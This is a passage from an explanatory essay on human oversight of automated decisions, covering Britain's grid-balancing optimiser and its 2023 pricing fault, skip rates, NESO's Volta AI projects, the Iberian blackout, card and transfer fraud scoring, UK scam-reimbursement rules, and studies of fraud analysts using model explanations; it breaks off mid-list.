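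An engineer can therefore judge whether the total looks right and whether any price or unit looks strange, but cannot redo the calculation. The more important decision comes earlier, when engineers set how much power they require from each zone. If they ask the battery zone for 100 MW when it could cheaply supply 200, the result will be too expensive even if the optimiser selects the best possible 100 MW. Loukarakis and Dolan note that the split between zones was not yet automated.

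### The fault of December 2023

ESO launched bulk dispatch on 12 December 2023 for batteries and other small units. After three days, ESO stopped using it for batteries because the software was selecting some extremely expensive actions. The other small units stayed on the system.

ESO (2023) told the industry on 20 December that there had been four such cases and that the software had not flagged them correctly to its users. One led to a "manifest error", the market's term for an obvious mistake that it can correct afterwards. Four months of testing had not produced the combination that caused the fault, a battery with very fast changes in output and a very high price.

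Loukarakis and Dolan later explained what went wrong. A battery's owner can set a different price for each half-hour. If the battery has to reach a new output at 22:00, it starts to move shortly before, so some of the energy belongs to the previous half-hour. The software priced all of it at the rate that applied from 22:00. Their illustration has one price of £99,999 per megawatt-hour and another of £128. If a battery delivers an average of 10 MW in the last 30 seconds before the hour, the energy costs about £11 at the lower price and more than £8,300 at the higher one. (The accounts disagree about the prices in the real cases. ESO gave £9,999, and Holness-Mckenzie reports actions as high as £99,000.)

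The optimiser's wrong cost also went to the programs that should have warned the engineers about high prices. This matters more for oversight than the original mistake, because the engineers were supposed to catch expensive actions and relied on those warnings. Six months before the launch, a company had asked whether the software would have a price above which it would never use a unit. NESO answered that the first release would not, but that engineers would see the prices and could remove instructions. A simple rule that compared each owner's submitted price with a limit, without using the optimiser's calculation, would have been a more independent check.

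A fix followed on 8 January 2024, and batteries returned to bulk dispatch the same day. A similar pricing error occurred later when a battery changed its declared limits during an instruction. In another case, engineers mistakenly asked for so much power that the software had to use very expensive units, and the warnings were not clear enough. The software had worked as designed, so improving the optimiser would not have prevented the mistake. ESO corrected the pricing error and improved the warnings on 6 February.

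Engineers could still instruct batteries manually after the relaunch. Holness-Mckenzie found that the number of battery instructions doubled in the first week but the volume of energy rose by only 8%, because engineers were spreading similar requests over more units. ESO had advertised 300 instructions several times an hour, but the average number of batteries instructed at the same time rose only from 2.7 to 4.4.

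Modo Energy (2024) reports a larger change over eight weeks, with weekly battery volume 47% higher than in the eight weeks before and about half of it going through the new platform. The comparison cannot separate the software's effect from changes in weather and demand over the winter, but it suggests that engineers needed some time to start using the tool.

### What a skip rate measures

A battery owner sees a "skip" when the control room uses a more expensive unit although the battery was available. NESO measures skips in five-minute periods:

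skip rate = cheaper energy available but not used / total energy needed

NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Forum* (2026) gives an example in which the control room needs 5 MWh and each available unit offers 1 MWh. The control room uses the first, second, fifth, sixth and ninth cheapest units. It skips the third and fourth, so the skip rate is 2/5, or 40%. If one of the skipped units was holding back power for frequency response, and engineers used one of the expensive units to get that unit into position for the same purpose, NESO's newer method removes both from the calculation and the rate falls to 1/4, or 25%.

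The reported skip rate has depended heavily on how a skip is defined. In 2023 a trade body claimed that the control room skipped large batteries 80% of the time, as reported in Energy-Storage.news' *UK* (2023). ESO was then reporting that only 0.3% to 0.4% of its actions were out of price order without a recorded reason. Both figures could be correct, because ESO counted a limitation of its own tools as a valid reason. When engineers passed over a battery because instructing it took too long, ESO did not count it as an unexplained skip, even though battery owners were complaining about exactly these cases.

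Under the newer measure, the average battery skip rate fell from 49% in the first half of 2025 to 38% in the first half of 2026, according to ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform*. The rate for pumped storage fell from 59% to 49%. Dispatch has therefore moved closer to price order. However, NESO changed several things in this period, including the way batteries report their availability, the software and the staffing of the battery desk, so these figures cannot show how much of the improvement came from the optimiser.

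### When is a skip good judgement?

The skip rate compares engineers' choices with the cheapest ones identifiable afterwards. It doesn't measure how often engineers overrule the software, because an engineer can skip a battery by following the software's advice. In January 2026, NESO was investigating causes of skips that included its older dispatch algorithm and its demand predictor. It had already found that the new platform had a "moderate impact" on skips, partly because the optimiser minimises the total cost over a period, which can mean paying more in some of the five-minute slots.

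Many other skips are unavoidable or harmless. A unit may be unable to change its output fast enough, although the method counts its full capacity as available. Engineers may save a battery's charge for a later hour when power will be more expensive. They also have to act before they know what demand and wind will be, while the skip rate assumes perfect hindsight. NESO estimated that the average rate, then 32%, could not fall below about 21%, though it called this figure indicative.

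The skips also cost less than one might expect from the percentages. NESO put their cost in 2025 at about £2.9 million a month, or 3.5% of what it spent on balancing energy in its main market. It considers this an overestimate, because the calculation treats each five-minute period separately and doesn't account for the fact that a battery used now may be empty later. The consultancy LCP Delta checked the method and agreed. A high skip rate can still do harm not counted in this figure. For example, investors may build fewer batteries if they expect the control room to ignore them.

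Using the unit that is cheapest at the moment can cost more overall. Suppose a battery behind a congested power line plans to sell 50 MWh at five o'clock. The line is full, so NESO accepts the battery's bid to hold the energy back. The battery then sells the same 50 MWh for six o'clock. The line is still full, so NESO has to accept a second bid. In its July 2026 update, NESO calls this "repetitive re-trading" and associates more than £58 million of costs with choosing units in price order in such places. An engineer might have saved money by skipping the battery and reducing a wind farm's output instead, even at a higher price. NESO's published skip rates exclude actions taken to manage congestion.

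Other skips are failures. An engineer may choose a familiar gas plant out of habit, or may not have time to look at the batteries. One of NESO's hypotheses is that engineers prefer certain kinds of plant when conditions are difficult. NESO had not finished testing this or the broader effect of individual operators' decisions when it presented its findings in January 2026.

The Dinorwig case shows why it is hard to sort skips into the two groups. The engineers were probably right given the tools they had that evening, and an audit of their choice alone would find nothing to improve. The failure was that they had no quick way to instruct 33 batteries. "Fast dispatch", a version of the optimiser that ESO then planned, addresses this. It should produce a solution in less than ten seconds for corrections that last less than ten minutes.

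To tell whether engineers change the software's proposals out of judgement or habit, NESO needs to know what the software proposed, what the engineer changed and why. The January plans include systems that log key decisions with their reasons. These records would be more useful than a lower skip rate alone. NESO has proposed a skip-rate target of about 30%, which could encourage engineers to accept the software's batch even when they have a good reason to change it. NESO also warns that a lower rate does not guarantee a lower cost.

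### Engineers set limits and the optimiser chooses

NESO's plans for 2026 extend this division of work to congested parts of the grid. In an earlier stage, the software uses fixed rules to help engineers relieve a congested line with a group of instructions. In the next stage, called optimisation within a constraint, engineers specify the overall requirement and the optimiser finds the combination of units that meets it. Similarly, engineers had to instruct each wind farm separately, but NESO has described a new tool that would let them set a total and leave the software to select the farms.

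The software has to account for more than price because units differ in how much they affect the line. Suppose turning down wind farm A by 1 MW costs £60 and takes 0.8 MW off the line, while turning down farm B by the same amount costs £40 and takes off 0.4 MW. Each megawatt taken off the line costs £75 with A and £100 with B, so A is the better choice despite its higher price. A computer can make this comparison for hundreds of units faster and more reliably than a person.

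The engineer still decides how close to its limit to run the line. If the limit is 500 MW, keeping the flow to 475 MW leaves room for a forecast error but means turning down more wind. The right margin depends on things an experienced engineer may know about, such as an approaching storm or equipment that has been giving trouble. Setting the margin seems a better use of the engineer's time than checking 40 instructions in a minute, provided the engineer can see how much more wind has to be turned down for each extra megawatt of margin.

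By July 2026, according to NESO's update, engineers could send instructions to several units at once from a price list sorted by service and covering every type of unit. NESO has also considered letting the software automatically extend instructions that are about to expire. Engineers would then supervise the extensions instead of issuing each one themselves.

NESO makes some decisions itself rather than leaving them to the engineer on shift or the optimiser. To deal with repetitive re-trading, it is considering a rule that would use generators before batteries behind a congested line. The control room would then deliberately pass over some cheaper batteries. Another option is to add the expected cost of re-trading to the prices on the engineer's screen, but NESO says that current technology cannot predict the market's behaviour in real time. A fixed order is cruder and would sometimes be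 wrong, but an engineer can apply it under pressure and an outsider can check whether it was followed.

### Volta and the test in shadow mode

The machine learning in these plans comes from Volta, NESO's programme to develop AI tools for the control room. NESO's *The Volta programme* describes several projects, at different stages, with outside partners.

The Real Time Predictor, a project with the University of Oxford and IBM, gives engineers balancing the grid a forecast of electricity demand. The existing predictor uses the Box-Jenkins method, a statistical technique that projects patterns in past data forward. In September 2025 NESO said it had built a similar method into its new platform and hoped to add machine learning later. NESO's *Volta*, the project's public summary, mentions savings of £43 million. This figure assumes that the tool reduces the average error by 50 MW in every hour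 of a year and that each megawatt-hour costs £100 (50 × 8,760 hours × £100 is about £43.8 million). It does not show whether the tool can achieve that reduction.

The Advanced Scheduling Adviser is meant to help engineers decide, from a day ahead to four hours ahead, which plants should be ready. Engineers now make these decisions through a largely manual process of 47 steps. NESO's project registration, *Volta* (2025), describes a £1 million proof of concept with Faculty AI. The tool must recommend plants, explain each recommendation and let engineers change its assumptions. The project was to use historical data and end at what NESO classes as bench-scale research, well short of a tool for live use.

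A third project, the Grand Optimiser, is a partnership with Tapestry, part of Alphabet's innovation lab. It is meant to produce a design for how the optimisers should work together, a development plan and a mock-up of the screens, but will not by itself put an AI dispatcher into the control room.

The important test is shadow mode, in which a tool makes recommendations on live data while engineers run the grid as usual. Ahmadi's *Control room evolution* contains a roadmap, updated in the third quarter of 2025, that includes shadowing for the Real Time Predictor and the Scheduling Adviser, and then for the complete system. NESO's July 2026 update reports no shadow run and still describes Volta as a longer-term programme that is "exploring" new technology, so no published result shows whether the tools would have made better decisions than the engineers.

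Shadow mode can show how often a tool's forecast beats the existing one and how often its plan would have broken a limit, but not how engineers will behave once they see the tool's advice. To test that, NESO could record engineers' choices before and after they see it, as studies of automation bias do. The trial would need to include some bad recommendations, in a simulator, because a good tool may make too few mistakes in a normal month to reveal the bias.

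The case for better tools is strong. An independent review that NESO commissioned in 2025 made 33 recommendations, and in its summary of the work on data and AI, NESO warns that the complexity of the grid "will soon exceed un-aided human cognitive capacity". But *Volta* (2025), NESO's progress report on new forecasting models, describes how forecasters still prepare estimates for each half-hour and staff update them manually during the day. If software takes over these updates, staff risk losing their skills in the way Bainbridge described.

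The same review proposes modest roles for language models in the control room. NESO plans to explore one tool for free text and another for business processes, and also wants software that fills in reports and checks them for missing or wrong data. Mistakes in these tasks are easier to catch than mistakes in a dispatch instruction, because a person can compare a report with the records before anyone acts on it. Engineers would lose that check if they used a generated summary instead of the records during an incident.

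### Who has the final say?

NERC, the North American standards body, said in a November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations that operators should have the final input. Britain's bulk dispatch met this principle on the day it went wrong, because engineers could remove any instruction before it was sent. But being able to remove an instruction is of little use when the warning system has the same fault as the recommendation.

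Software can instead let the engineer choose between plans. TenneT, which runs the Dutch transmission grid, has developed GridOptions, a tool that suggests ways to reroute power by changing connections inside substations, and the engineer picks one. The tool is used to manage congestion a day ahead, so it is not evidence about second-by-second balancing. Working a day ahead gives the engineer more time, and the engineer can learn more about the trade-offs by comparing two or three plans than by approving a single batch.

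### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025 almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. In March 2026 an expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators, published its final report, which did not identify AI as a cause. The blackout is still relevant because it shows what control-room operators can do when a problem develops over half an hour, and how little they can do in the last minute and a half.

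The central problem was voltage, which operators have to control separately from frequency. Frequency is nearly the same across a connected grid, but voltage differs from place to place. If voltage rises too far, protective devices disconnect power plants to prevent damage. Operators can lower it with shunt reactors, large coils that absorb the reactive power pushing voltage up. In Spain, control-room staff switched these reactors by hand. Many wind and solar plants also ran at a fixed ratio of reactive to active power, so they did not adjust when the voltage around them changed.

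Power and voltage on the grid oscillated from about 12:03 to 12:08 and again from about 12:19 to 12:22. Operators in Spain and France had time to reduce Spain's exports to France, change how a direct-current link between the countries was operating and connect more lines within Spain. These actions calmed the oscillations but also tended to raise the voltage, because lightly loaded lines produce reactive power.

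The final sequence began at about 12:32:00, when voltage rose and some small generators disconnected. Larger losses followed in southern Spain from 12:32:57. Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which pushed the voltage higher and caused more plants to disconnect. By 12:33:24 the Iberian grid had collapsed, even though automatic systems had cut off customers as frequency fell.

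The sequence took 84 seconds, and the largest losses came in the last ten or so. An operator would have had to recognise that the voltage problem was spreading, choose the right reactors and switch them before the plants disconnected. Giving an operator the final say over each action would have made no difference at that speed. The decisions that could have helped were which plants to run that day, how they should respond to voltage and whether the reactors should switch automatically.

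## How is a payment judged in a fraction of a second, and who can reverse the decision?

A card payment takes less time than the final collapse of the Iberian grid, and nobody at the bank reviews it while it happens. Unlike a grid operator, a bank can often undo the result. It can refund a fraudulent purchase, and a shopper whose card is declined can confirm that the purchase was genuine and try again. Bank transfers are much harder to undo, so it is more important to stop a fraudulent one before the money leaves.

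### From the shop to the bank and back

Suppose someone pays £100 for a pair of shoes online.

1. The shop sends the card details and the amount to its acquirer, the bank or payment company that handles its card payments.
2. The acquirer forwards the request to a card network such as Visa or Mastercard.
3. The network calculates a fraud score and sends it to the issuer with the request.
4. The issuer checks the card, the available money and its own fraud rules, then approves or declines.
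5. The answer returns to the shop along the same route.

The network scores the payment, but the issuer decides whether to approve it. Visa says issuers answer within seconds. *What AI builders can learn from fraud models that run in 300 milliseconds*, a trade article that circulates as an anonymous repost, reports that Mastercard requests typically reach the issuer in less than 300 milliseconds.

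If the issuer's system is down, the network answers in its place. Nilson Report's *Visa Adds Artificial Intelligence to Stand-In Processing* explains that this takes milliseconds and that issuers set the limits in advance. A patent, *System, Method, and Computer Program Product for Dynamic Authorization Response Timeout*, describes a similar arrangement for issuers that are slow to reply. If the issuer has not replied when the normal time and an extension run out, the system answers using the issuer's rules.

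When the issuer approves a payment, it reserves the amount in the customer's account but does not yet pay the shop. The banks settle with each other later.

### What goes into the score

Visa Advanced Authorization scores every payment on Visa's network, according to the company's guide for issuers. It uses more than 500 attributes and up to two years of account history, according to Visa's *Risk Essentials*. An older trade article, PaymentsJournal's *Using Artificial Intelligence, Visa Is Combatting Fraud*, reports that the calculation takes about one millisecond.

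Issuers use a second product, Visa Risk Manager, to write the rules that turn a score into a refusal. A rule might decline any online purchase over £500 from a foreign shop if the purchase's score is among the highest 1%. Machine learning produces the score, but the last step is a fixed rule that an analyst at the issuer can read and change.

Mastercard's equivalent is Decision Intelligence, which the company said in 2024 helped banks score 143 billion transactions a year. Mastercard also announced a Pro version that year, which examines the relationships between the parties to a payment in less than 50 milliseconds. According to Mastercard's *Decision Intelligence* product page, the system can score payments from any network and comes with rule sets written by experts. Mastercard describes the Pro version as generative AI, but the bank receives a score and no generated text, so for the people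 who oversee it, the Pro version is like the other machine-learning models.

Some scores are designed to detect one kind of attack. In an enumeration attack, criminals try many combinations of card details until one works. Visa offers a score for these attacks, trained on more than 15 billion transactions, that takes 20 milliseconds. An issuer can combine the score with a rule that declines the most suspicious attempts.

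Traditional fraud models often use gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Engineers define the inputs, such as the number of purchases in the past hour, so an analyst can check whether a card made six purchases in that time. Visa's *Large transaction models* (2026) describes a newer approach that applies the transformer, the architecture behind large language models, to vast amounts of transaction data. The patterns a transformer learns are harder to check because they don't come with labels like "purchases in the past hour".

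The published results come from the companies that sell the systems. Mastercard claims that the Pro version raises fraud detection by 20% on average and by up to 300% in some cases, but these figures come from "initial modelling". A rise of 300% means catching four times as much fraud, which is possible only where the older system caught a quarter of it or less. A higher detection rate also means little without the false positive rate, because any system catches more fraud if it refuses more payments.

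Visa claims that its score prevents $28 billion of fraud a year, a total that includes an estimate of what would have happened to payments that never went through. Visa also reports that a Latin American issuer cut its false declines by 90% with the score and the rule-writing tool. That is an improvement only if fraud did not rise at the same time, since an issuer can reduce false declines by approving more payments.

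### When is it worth refusing a payment?

Let p be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, L the loss if the bank approves a fraud, and c the cost of refusing an honest customer. Approving the payment costs p × L on average, and refusing it costs (1 − p) × c. The bank should refuse when

p × L > (1 − p) × c

or, rearranged, when

p > c / (L + c)

With L = £100 and c = £10, the threshold is 10/110, or about 9%. The bank should therefore approve a £100 payment that has an 8% chance of being fraudulent. If c stays the same, the threshold falls to 1% for a £1,000 payment and rises to 33% for a £20 payment.

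The rule works only if p is a real probability, meaning that about nine in 100 of the payments the model rates at 9% turn out to be fraudulent. A score from 0 to 99 is not automatically a probability, so the bank must first compare scores with past outcomes.

The value of c is harder to estimate. It includes the lost fee, the phone call to the bank and the chance that the customer stops using the card. PaymentsJournal cites a study in which 51% of wrongly refused cardholders used another card, but the figure doesn't show how many went back to the first one. If c were £50 instead of £10, the threshold for a £100 payment would be 33% instead of 9%. The fraud model can't determine c, because the bank has to decide how much it cares about annoying an honest customer.

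A bank can also pause a payment and check it. Suppose a check costs £3 and always gives the right answer. It is worth doing if approving and refusing would each cost more than £3 on average. For a £100 payment, that means any p between 3% and 70%. The bank should approve the payment without a check if p is below that range, and refuse it if p is above. Real reviewers make mistakes, which narrows the range.

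### Why most alarms are false

Fraud is rare, so even an accurate system flags mostly honest payments. Consider 1,000,000 payments with these invented but plausible inputs:

- 0.1% of the payments are fraudulent, which makes 1,000.
- The system catches 80% of the fraud, or 800 payments.
- It also flags 0.5% of the 999,000 honest payments, or 4,995.

Only 800 of the 5,795 flags, or 14%, are correct. At five minutes per flag, reviewing them all would take about 483 hours, or an eight-hour day for 60 people. At the same rates, the 143 billion transactions a year in Mastercard's announcement would produce about 2.3 million flags a day and require more than 23,000 reviewers.

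Refusing all 5,795 payments could still make sense. With L = £100 and c = £10, it would prevent £80,000 of fraud and cost £49,950 by wrongly refusing customers. But some of the 5,795 will have a probability of fraud below 9%, and the bank would do better to approve those.

Real fraud rates are lower than in the example. In 2024 about 0.015% of card payments by number were fraudulent, or roughly one in 6,700, according to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* from the EU's banking regulator (EBA) and the euro area's central bank (ECB). At that rate, the system would catch 120 frauds and flag almost 5,000 honest payments, so only about 2% of flags would be right. Refusing every flagged payment would cost four times as much as it saved.

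This comparison is somewhat too pessimistic, because the official rate leaves out fraud attempts that banks blocked, which a screening system also processes. Rates also vary widely between kinds of payment. The EBA and ECB found that card fraud was about 17 times more common in payments to recipients outside the European Economic Area than in domestic ones. An issuer can therefore make better use of its reviewers by setting different thresholds for different kinds of payment.

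In the original example, raising detection from 80% to 90% would increase the share of correct flags only from 14% to 15%, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 24%. The analysts who choose the threshold thus have far more influence than any single reviewer. If an analyst's rule change makes the system flag 0.6% of honest payments instead of 0.5%, another 1,000 honest customers per million payments will have trouble paying. The analyst can estimate this beforehand by running the new rule on past payments, and can withdraw it within hours if complaints rise.

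### Cards and bank transfers

| EU and EEA, 2024 | Cards | Credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Value of fraud | €1.3 billion | €2.5 billion |
| Fraud as a share of total value | 0.033% | 0.001% |
| Share of losses that customers bore | 38% | About 85% |

A low fraud rate can be misleading. In these EBA and ECB figures, transfers look safer because their total value is enormous, but they account for more stolen money, and customers bear most of the losses.

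A cardholder can dispute a card payment, and the issuer can then demand the money from the merchant's side. The process doesn't require anyone to work out why the fraud model approved the payment. According to Seamless Chex's *Visa Chargeback Rules*, a guide from a payments vendor, the merchant has 30 days to answer, and a second round allows another 30. If the two sides still disagree, either can ask for a binding decision.

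A dispute may also move the loss from the issuer to the shop, which makes L in the formula small for the issuer. The issuer's best threshold is then higher than it would be if the issuer and the shop were one company.

An instant transfer usually has no comparable procedure. The money reaches the other account almost at once, and criminals pass it on through "mule" accounts, which they control or whose owners help them. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study for Britain's payments regulator, found that sending firms recovered only 16% of the value of reimbursable scam claims.

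Banks therefore want a score before the money leaves. Visa (2026) announced an enhanced version of A2A Protect, its fraud score for transfers between accounts, on 1 September. Visa claims it prevents over 50% more fraud and cuts unnecessary alerts by over 40%. These figures cover both missed fraud and false alarms, but they come from the company selling the product.

### The customer's own confirmation

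The first person who can stop a fraudulent payment is usually the customer. EU law requires strong customer authentication for many electronic payments, which means two separate proofs of identity, such as a password and a phone. According to the EBA and ECB, customers completed it for about 77% of electronic credit transfers by value in 2024 but only 40% of electronic card payments by number, partly because contactless payments often do not require it. A payment company with a low overall fraud rate may also skip the check if its risk-analysis software rates the payment as safe, so in those cases software decides whether the customer is asked to authenticate.

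Card payments made with the check had lower fraud rates than those made without it. The reverse was true for transfers, probably because banks ask for the check more often when a transfer is large or risky.

Authentication proves who is paying, but it does not stop authorised push payment (APP) scams, in which criminals persuade the real customer to send the money, for example by pretending to be the bank. Asking the customer "Do you really want to pay?" achieves little because the criminal has already given them a reason to say yes. Manipulation of the payer accounted for more than half the value of fraudulent transfers in the EBA and ECB data.

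A better check gives the customer a fact that contradicts the criminal's story. One British firm added a sign to its app that shows customers whether the bank is really calling them. It introduced new detection rules at the same time, so the separate effects of the two changes are unknown. The firm told Frontier Economics that the number of bank impersonation scams reported by customers fell by more than 70%.

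### Staff who interrupt a scam

Some scams end only when staff talk to the victim. Firms told Frontier Economics that this can take several calls, sometimes lasting hours, and that some customers still refuse to believe they are being deceived. These conversations would take far longer than the five minutes per case in the earlier example.

One large firm spent £3.6 million on fraud prevention staff, which increased its capacity by 42%, and also bought new detection technology. It reported that the share of scam value it detected before the payment completed rose by 43% after 2021 and reached 53% in 2025, which implies a starting point of about 37%. Another firm increased its weekly alerts by 207% and the value of fraud prevented by 193%. The value prevented per alert therefore fell by only about 5%, which suggests the firm had not run out of useful cases to review. Both accounts come from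 the firms themselves, and neither includes the number of honest customers whose payments were stopped.

Screening remains weak for small one-off payments. One firm called its prevention of such scams "almost non-existent", because alerts on them would overwhelm its staff. The decision rule also lets many small losses through, since a small L leads to a high threshold.

### Britain's power to delay a payment

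British law gives staff time for these conversations. A bank must normally deliver a transfer by the end of the next business day, and since 30 October 2024, the starting date that Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) gives, it may take longer over a suspicious one. The conditions are in regulation 86 of *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* (2017):

- The payer's bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer.
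- It must establish these grounds by the end of the business day after it receives the order.
- It may use the delay only to contact the payer or another relevant party and decide whether to make the payment.
- The delay must be no longer than necessary and must end by the close of the fourth business day after the order.

If a customer orders a transfer on Monday, for example, the bank must have grounds for a delay by the end of Tuesday. By then it must also tell the customer about the delay, the reasons and anything they need to do, unless telling them would break another law. It must decide by the end of Friday. According to Financial Institutions News' *Payment Delay Regulations to take effect on 30 October* (2024), the amendment makes the bank liable when it uses the power to delay a payment.

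Banks don't have to delay payments. The Financial Conduct Authority explains in its draft guidance, *GC24/5* (2024), that the aim is to give firms more time when they need it while limiting the effect on legitimate payments. Regulation 86 does not specify whether a high model score alone counts as reasonable grounds. A bank is in a stronger position if it can cite specific facts, such as a new payee and a customer who has just been on a long phone call, than if it has only a score.

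Because the payment is held for a few days, the reviewer can gather information that the model does not have. A useful override depends on such information, which grid engineers checking a batch of instructions rarely had.

### Who pays when the bank gets it wrong?

Since 7 October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of domestic APP scams, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. A firm may deduct up to £100 from a claim and may refuse one if the customer was grossly negligent, but it can do neither if a vulnerability affected the customer's ability to protect themselves. The scheme does not cover international payments, payments to crypto exchanges or most payments between a customer's own accounts.

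Under the decision rule, a receiving bank that previously reimbursed nobody had an L of zero and no direct financial reason to block a scam payment. The average scam payment after the change was £749, and the receiving bank's share is now about £375, so with c = £10 its threshold should be 2.6%. For a sending bank that used to refund every victim in full, L has fallen by half, so it has somewhat less to gain from stopping a scam. Frontier Economics found the clearest new incentive among receiving banks, as expected from the decision rule, although banks that already refunded many victims said the scheme reinforced what they were doing.

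In the first year, the monthly value of scams was about 21% lower than in 2023, equivalent to £73 million a year. The share of losses that firms reimbursed rose from 54% to 65%. PSR (2026), the payments regulator's data page, gives a higher rate of 88% for the 18 months to March 2026, mainly because the regulator leaves out claims that firms judged ineligible.

It is unclear how much of the fall the scheme caused, because the rules applied to every firm at once and left no comparison group. Frontier Economics relies partly on evidence that the firms with the most fraud reduced it the most. On the receiving side, the five worst firms cut it by 52% to 94%. This is consistent with the scheme having worked, but firms with an unusually bad starting period would tend to improve anyway. Frontier Economics concludes that the scheme caused at least part of the fall, while the regulator, the PSR, attributes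 the whole fall to it in its summary.

Some criminals may also have moved to payments outside the scheme. Losses from international APP scams rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, and losses through crypto exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million. Crypto scams were already growing before the scheme started, so the scheme cannot explain all of that increase.

Whether a customer gets a refund afterwards depends heavily on which firm handles the claim. One firm rejected 28% of claims by value because the customer had not taken enough care, while most larger firms did this in fewer than 1% of cases or never. Five firms classed 20% of claim value as ordinary disputes with a seller, while others classed 2% or less that way. Differences in customers and record-keeping explain part of the variation, but one consumer group described two cases with the same facts in which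 one bank refunded the victim within five days and another refused. A customer who disagrees can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service. At most firms, customers did so in one or two of every 100 claims, but at four firms the rate was between 4 and 13 per 100.

### Customers whom banks stop by mistake

Banks hear about missed fraud more often than about honest payments they wrongly refused. Customers who lose money to fraud usually tell the bank, but a customer whose card is refused in a shop may pay with another card and say nothing, so the bank never finds out that the purchase was honest. If the bank later trains a model on its own records, that payment may be missing or may even count as a fraud that the system prevented. To measure properly how often it refuses honest payments, a bank has to spend some money on a test in which it approves a small random sample of the payments it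 would normally refuse and sees how many turn out to be fraudulent.

The public evidence is correspondingly thin. Firms told Frontier Economics that they had added warnings, questions, delays and freezes, and one admitted it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before". But they supplied no comparable figures on how many payments they held, how many of those were legitimate or how long customers waited. Use of Faster Payments, Britain's instant transfer system, kept growing, so the extra checks have not driven people away in large numbers.

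This gap makes it uncertain whether the scheme's benefits exceed its costs. Frontier Economics estimates a net benefit of £17 to £29 million a year, based on £73 million less fraud and £44 to £56 million in extra costs for firms, but it leaves out the cost to honest customers. If each wrongly stopped payment cost £10, 1.7 to 2.9 million extra mistakes a year would cancel the benefit. That is about one in 2,000 of the roughly five billion payments that Faster Payments carries each year. The firms may well have made fewer mistakes than that, and Frontier Economics considers its estimate of the benefit conservative, but nobody has published the data to check.

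A frozen account does much more harm than a declined purchase. The customer may be unable to pay rent or buy food, and the bank may be unable to explain why, because British money-laundering law can forbid it to reveal an investigation. If freezing an honest customer's account costs that customer £500, a freeze to prevent a £1,000 loss is justified only when the probability of fraud is above 33%, compared with 1% if the mistake costs £10. A score high enough to justify a text message or a short delay may therefore be far too low to justify a freeze. The harm grows each day the account stays frozen, so a quick review matters more here than in any other part of the system. The EU's AI Act will not necessarily require such a review, because its list of high-risk uses makes an exception for fraud detection.

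### When an AI agent makes the purchase

AI agents can now search for a product and pay for it on a customer's behalf. Larridin, a site that tracks companies' use of AI, reports that Visa has completed hundreds of such payments with partners and expects millions of consumers to buy this way by the 2026 holiday season. Visa would profit if that forecast proved right.

The customer can consent in two ways. If the agent fills a basket and the customer approves it, the customer is in the loop. The customer can also set limits in advance, such as telling the agent to buy running shoes for up to £100. The agent can then pay without the customer seeing the purchase, even while the customer is asleep.

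Visa's Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard's Agent Pay, both announced in April 2025, give an AI agent a token in place of the card number. The network can link the token to a particular agent and to limits the customer has set. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, adds a cryptographic signature to the agent's requests so a shop can tell an approved agent from a malicious bot.

These checks can establish that the agent is genuine and has permission to spend, but they are less useful if it misinterprets what the customer wants. Suppose the agent buys shoes for £95 in the wrong size from a shop that accepts no returns. The token is valid, the price is within the limit, and no criminal is involved, so an accurate fraud score would be low. Yet the customer never agreed to this particular purchase. To settle the dispute, the issuer would need a reliable record of the customer's instruction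 and of the information the agent received before it paid. The same record would help if a fraudulent website had carried out an APP scam by deceiving the agent instead of the customer.

Fraud models may also misclassify purchases made by agents. An agent can run in a data centre, shop for many customers and complete purchases within seconds, all of which raise the fraud score in a model trained on human shoppers. Until issuers have enough examples of honest agent purchases, they will have to either decline more legitimate payments or raise the score at which they decline, which criminals could exploit by posing as agents.

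## Do human fraud reviewers make better decisions than the model alone?

A fraud analyst who only reads the screen has much the same data as the model, so the review may not improve the decision. Two linked experiments tested this with the same three professional analysts, who reviewed real purchases from a large online retailer. The analysts' decisions lost the retailer somewhat less money than its model would have lost on the same purchases, but the difference may be due to chance. A model retrained on only 1,000 purchases did about as well as the analysts.

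The retailer's model gives each purchase a risk score from 0 to 1,000. The software approves purchases that score below 500 (82.1% of the total) and declines those above 617 (3.2%). Analysts review most of the rest, where the model's score is least conclusive. A person has the best chance of improving on the model's decision in these cases, but they are also the hardest to judge.

### The 2021 experiment

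Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, ran their test in three stages. The analysts first saw only the purchase data, such as the addresses and the card's history. They then saw the model's score as well, and finally an explanation of the score. Each explanation listed the six inputs that affected the score most, in red if they raised the risk and in green if they lowered it. Three methods produced these lists:

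- LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a purchase and fits a simple formula to the scores that the model gives them.
- SHAP divides the score among the inputs according to how much each one adds, on average, to different combinations of the others.
- TreeInterpreter follows the purchase through the model's decision trees and credits each change in the prediction to the input behind it.

The researchers chose 1,300 purchases, half of them fraudulent, so a coin toss would be right 50% of the time.

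| Analysts saw | Purchases | Correct decisions | Fraud caught | Honest purchases declined | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62% | 36% | 16% | 60 |
| Data and score | 200 | 51% | 25% | 20% | 45 |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 59% | 27% | 10% | 50 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 60% | 31% | 12% | 46 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 57% | 26% | 13% | 43 |

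The score made the analysts 15 seconds faster, but their accuracy fell to no better than random guessing. Adding explanations seemed to restore most of the lost accuracy, although the improvement over the score alone was small enough to be due to chance.

Even the fall from 62% to 51% is fairly weak evidence. Its p-value was 0.08, meaning a difference this large would appear about 8% of the time if the score had no effect. Jesus and colleagues set their limit at 10%, but many researchers require 5%. A standard calculation gives 90% intervals of roughly 56% to 68% for data only and 45% to 57% with the score, which overlap slightly.

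### The 2022 experiment

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, repeated the test under conditions closer to the analysts' normal work. They made five main changes:

- 15% of the purchases were fraudulent, the real rate among those that analysts review.
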